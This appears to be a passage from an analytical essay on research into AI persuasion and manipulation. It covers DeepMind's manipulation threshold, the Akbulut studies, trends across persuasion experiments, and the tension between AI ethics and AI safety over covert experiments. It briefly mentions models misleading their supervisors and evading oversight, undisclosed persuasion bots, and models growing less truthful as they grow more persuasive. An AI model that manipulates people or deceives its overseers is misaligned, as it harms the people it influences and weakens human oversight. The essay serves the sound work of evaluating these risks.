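DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially. It recommends weaker protection against theft for models that reach this threshold than for models that can automate AI research, because the harm would develop more slowly and society could defend itself. OpenAI relied on a similar premise when it dropped persuasion from its framework. The two companies disagree more about what a framework is for than about the danger. DeepMind keeps a provisional threshold for a risk it doesn't understand well, while OpenAI lists only risks that already meet its definition.

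DeepMind's framework classifies manipulation as misuse, where a person uses the model to influence others. It deals separately with the possibility that a model might mislead its own supervisors, under stealth and situational awareness, which concerns a model's ability to understand its circumstances and get around basic oversight. The April 2026 version added lower warning levels for some risks, but not for manipulation.

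When the threshold appeared, a DeepMind representative told Axios (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025) that the company had developed new evaluations with human participants. Akbulut and colleagues described these evaluations in March 2026. They ran nine studies with 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. A third of the participants only read cards that favoured one side, and the others talked with the model.

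| Subject | What participants decided | Beliefs, compared with reading cards | Actions, compared with reading cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Whether to support a national policy | Changed more often, with or without manipulation instructions | More willing to sign a petition; no detectable difference in donations |
| Finance | How to split a sum between a safe and a risky fund | Changed more often, with or without manipulation instructions | More willing to stake a bonus; no detectable difference in requests for an adviser |
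| Health | Which of two food supplements to prefer | Flipped more often with manipulation instructions; strengthened less often without them | No detectable difference |

A model's success at persuading people about policy is therefore weak evidence of whether it could push them towards a supplement. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), DeepMind's summary of the work, makes the same point and calls it a reason to test each high-stakes field separately. Results also varied by location. Those for India differed from those for Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, while Britain and the United States differed from each other in only 5 of 14. Most of the experiments described so far took place in Western countries, so a trend found in them might not hold elsewhere.

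In the policy studies, the model had most of its persuasive effect without instructions to manipulate, and adding them made no detectable difference. Training a model to avoid appeals to fear and guilt would remove something objectionable, but the model might remain just as persuasive.

King describes the method as a way to measure manipulation "in the real world", but adds that the behaviour occurred in a laboratory and may not predict what happens outside it. The caveat is more accurate, because participants were deciding about fictional funds, invented supplements and bonuses of a few dollars, whereas the threshold concerns severe harm. DeepMind has to extrapolate from these decisions to severe harm, and it hasn't published a rule for doing so. According to its model card, Gemini 3 Pro did not reach any of the Critical Capability Levels. That judgment is plausible, but outsiders can't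 derive it from the experiments alone.

In February, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues published the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an independent assessment that governments had requested. It concluded that, in experiments, AI-generated content can change beliefs as well as human-written content does. That conclusion is now too cautious for typed conversation, given the expert-persuader results that appeared four months later. The report also concluded that real-world manipulation with AI is documented but not yet widespread, which agrees with the evidence on reach.

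### Whether the results form a trend

Published studies found that models matched people in 2024 and beat experts in 2026. But the studies differed in nearly everything besides the models, so these results alone don't show steady progress.

| Study | Newest model | Human side | What changed hands | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | Crowd workers' texts | One written argument | No significant difference |
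| Salvi and colleagues | GPT-4 | Other participants | A short online debate | Significant lead only with personal information |
| Chen and colleagues, first experiment | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | A three-minute video | A conversation, or the video | No significant difference |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | Debaters, canvassers and crowd workers | A conversation of about 14 minutes | Lead of 4.1 to 8.2 points |

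The effect of changing the human side alone can be large. In the last of these studies, the same models' lead was 3.6 points smaller over elite debaters than over random crowd workers. At the 2025 rate of 1.59 points for each tenfold increase in training computation, a developer who wanted to gain 3.6 points would need about

10^(3.6 ÷ 1.59) ≈ 180 times

as much computation. Choosing a stronger opponent can therefore hide several years of progress, and choosing a weaker one can create the appearance of it.

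The format matters as much as the model. Persuasiveness appears to have risen since 2024 partly because studies switched from single texts to conversations, which are more persuasive even with the same model.

A fair reading must rely on comparisons in which only the model changed. In Anthropic's 2024 experiment, each new generation of Claude scored higher. In a 2025 comparison of two versions of GPT-4o released seven months apart, the newer one scored 3.5 points higher. OpenAI's r/changemyview tests used the same posts and human replies for each model, and scores rose from 38 to 77 before levelling off somewhere above 80, although the bell-curve calculation suggests that scores that high can hide further gains.

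The best evidence after 2024 comes from the Yale researchers who compared chatbots with campaign advertisements. In their earlier study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet only tied with the advertisements, but in August 2025 four newer models beat an immigration advertisement by 6.8 percentage points on average. Both studies compared chatbots with advertisements on the same subject, so a real improvement is the most likely explanation. The participants and the models' instructions may have differed, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

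The expert-persuader experiments also allow a comparison between models, because all the models argued the same ten issues under the same basic instructions and the researchers estimated a separate effect for each model. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, was consistently the most persuasive. It did better than ChatGPT-4o, which had the largest effect of any developer's model in the 2025 experiments. This suggests that the most persuasive models are improving.

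The models as a group show no such rise, although the newest were released months after the oldest. Their average effect was 13.9 points over the first two experiments and 12.9 points over all three. The third experiment used a partly different set of models, and differences between groups of persuadees could also account for the one-point change. GPT-5.4 is as recent as Claude Opus 4.6 but was less persuasive, so a later release date doesn't guarantee a larger effect.

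These comparisons support a rising trend in persuasiveness from 2023 to 2025, but only a modest improvement in the best model in the year since. No one yet knows whether the effect is approaching a ceiling. An average effect of 13 points on a 100-point scale leaves room for growth, but some people may be impossible to persuade in 15 minutes, which would limit that growth.

A company or public institute could settle much of this cheaply by including the same old model in every new experiment. If GPT-4o had a persuasive effect of 12 points in 2025 and only 10 in a later study, researchers would know that the later study was harder by about two points and could adjust the results for newer models. This fails if a company withdraws the old model, so a model that anybody can download is a better choice. Researchers would also have to keep the issues and the human comparators roughly constant.

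Even a reliable trend in persuasiveness would not establish a trend in harm. Safety readers usually know this, but it is easy to forget when looking at a chart. As the UK AI Security Institute points out in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models may become less truthful as they become more persuasive, so developers who compete on persuasiveness might make their models less truthful without intending to. On a chart of attitude change alone, this would look like progress because the chart would not show the loss of truthfulness.

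### Where the two readings meet

AI ethics and AI safety have little contact, but persuasion research brings them together because measuring how persuasive a model is involves testing it on people. Some of the best work belongs to both traditions.

In the Google DeepMind studies, for example, Akbulut and colleagues wanted to find out whether a model was approaching a dangerous capability, which is a safety question. Their definition of manipulation, though, draws on Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, whose work on hidden influence is central to the ethical objections. They distinguish "process harm", the wrong done to someone when a model tries to get around her judgment, whether or not she changes her mind, from "outcome harm", which occurs when she does change her mind and the change is bad for her. Ethics readers' complaints about the Zurich experiment are mostly about process harm, while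 safety thresholds are mostly about outcome harm. Measuring both takes little more work than measuring one.

The EU's AI Act is closer to the safety side here. As Akbulut and colleagues note, it prohibits manipulative techniques only when they cause significant harm or are likely to. A bot that lies about its identity to hundreds of people without changing anyone's mind might fall outside that prohibition, though a reader who cares about autonomy would still condemn it.

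The UK AI Security Institute supported the expert-persuader experiments and employs several of the researchers. Its concerns are typical of AI safety, but the studies passed ethics review and participants consented. The studies still compared models with people more reliably than the Zurich experiment did.

The researchers' decision to share their measurements but withhold the conversations also serves both sets of concerns. They withhold the conversations because the transcripts often contain personal information, and because anyone could use conversations labelled with their persuasive effect to train a more persuasive model. The second risk is real, since the 2025 experiments trained their reward model on conversations of this kind. However, withholding them means outsiders can't check how well the automated fact-checker assessed the conversations.

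The moderators of r/changemyview, who were most concerned with consent, also recommended OpenAI's offline safety test as the better method. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its framework eleven days before they went public, so it no longer had a formal reason to run the test.

Jaidka and Ahmed, who analysed the archive of Zurich comments, want audits of what persuasive systems write and want researchers to obtain a community's consent. Auditing existing text appeals to both AI ethics and AI safety readers because it harms nobody new, but this archive exists only because someone ran the covert experiment. Researchers who refuse to use such data lose evidence about how undisclosed bots behave, but using it may encourage other teams to collect more.

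The two traditions still disagree about whether to run particular experiments. Suppose a team proposes another covert experiment, and a pilot suggests that the effect will be close to zero. Safety readers could argue for running it because a reliable finding of no effect would be reassuring. An ethics committee would see the pilot as a reason to refuse, because deceiving people would achieve little. If the pilot instead suggested a large effect, safety readers would want the result more urgently, but the committee would have more reason to fear harm to the people deceived.

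Safety readers learn more about the threshold from experiments that come closer to severe harm, but a review board should be less willing to approve those experiments. DeepMind is already close to this problem. King says the company is exploring how to test manipulation ethically when the stakes are higher, for example on deeply held personal beliefs. Its existing studies involved considerable deception. Participants believed that the petitions, charities and investments were real, and learned otherwise only in a debriefing that included a compulsory quiz. An internal review board chaired by independent academics supervised the work, but DeepMind set up the board itself, and the tests were of its own product.

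Researchers can partly get round this by measuring persuasion attempts with simulated people, measuring effects on consenting volunteers at low stakes, and looking for signs of serious harm in records of real use. Each method misses something the others catch, and the last depends on companies giving outsiders access to conversations that users regarded as private. A safety reader would want that access for early warning, while an ethics reader would first ask whether the users had agreed to it.
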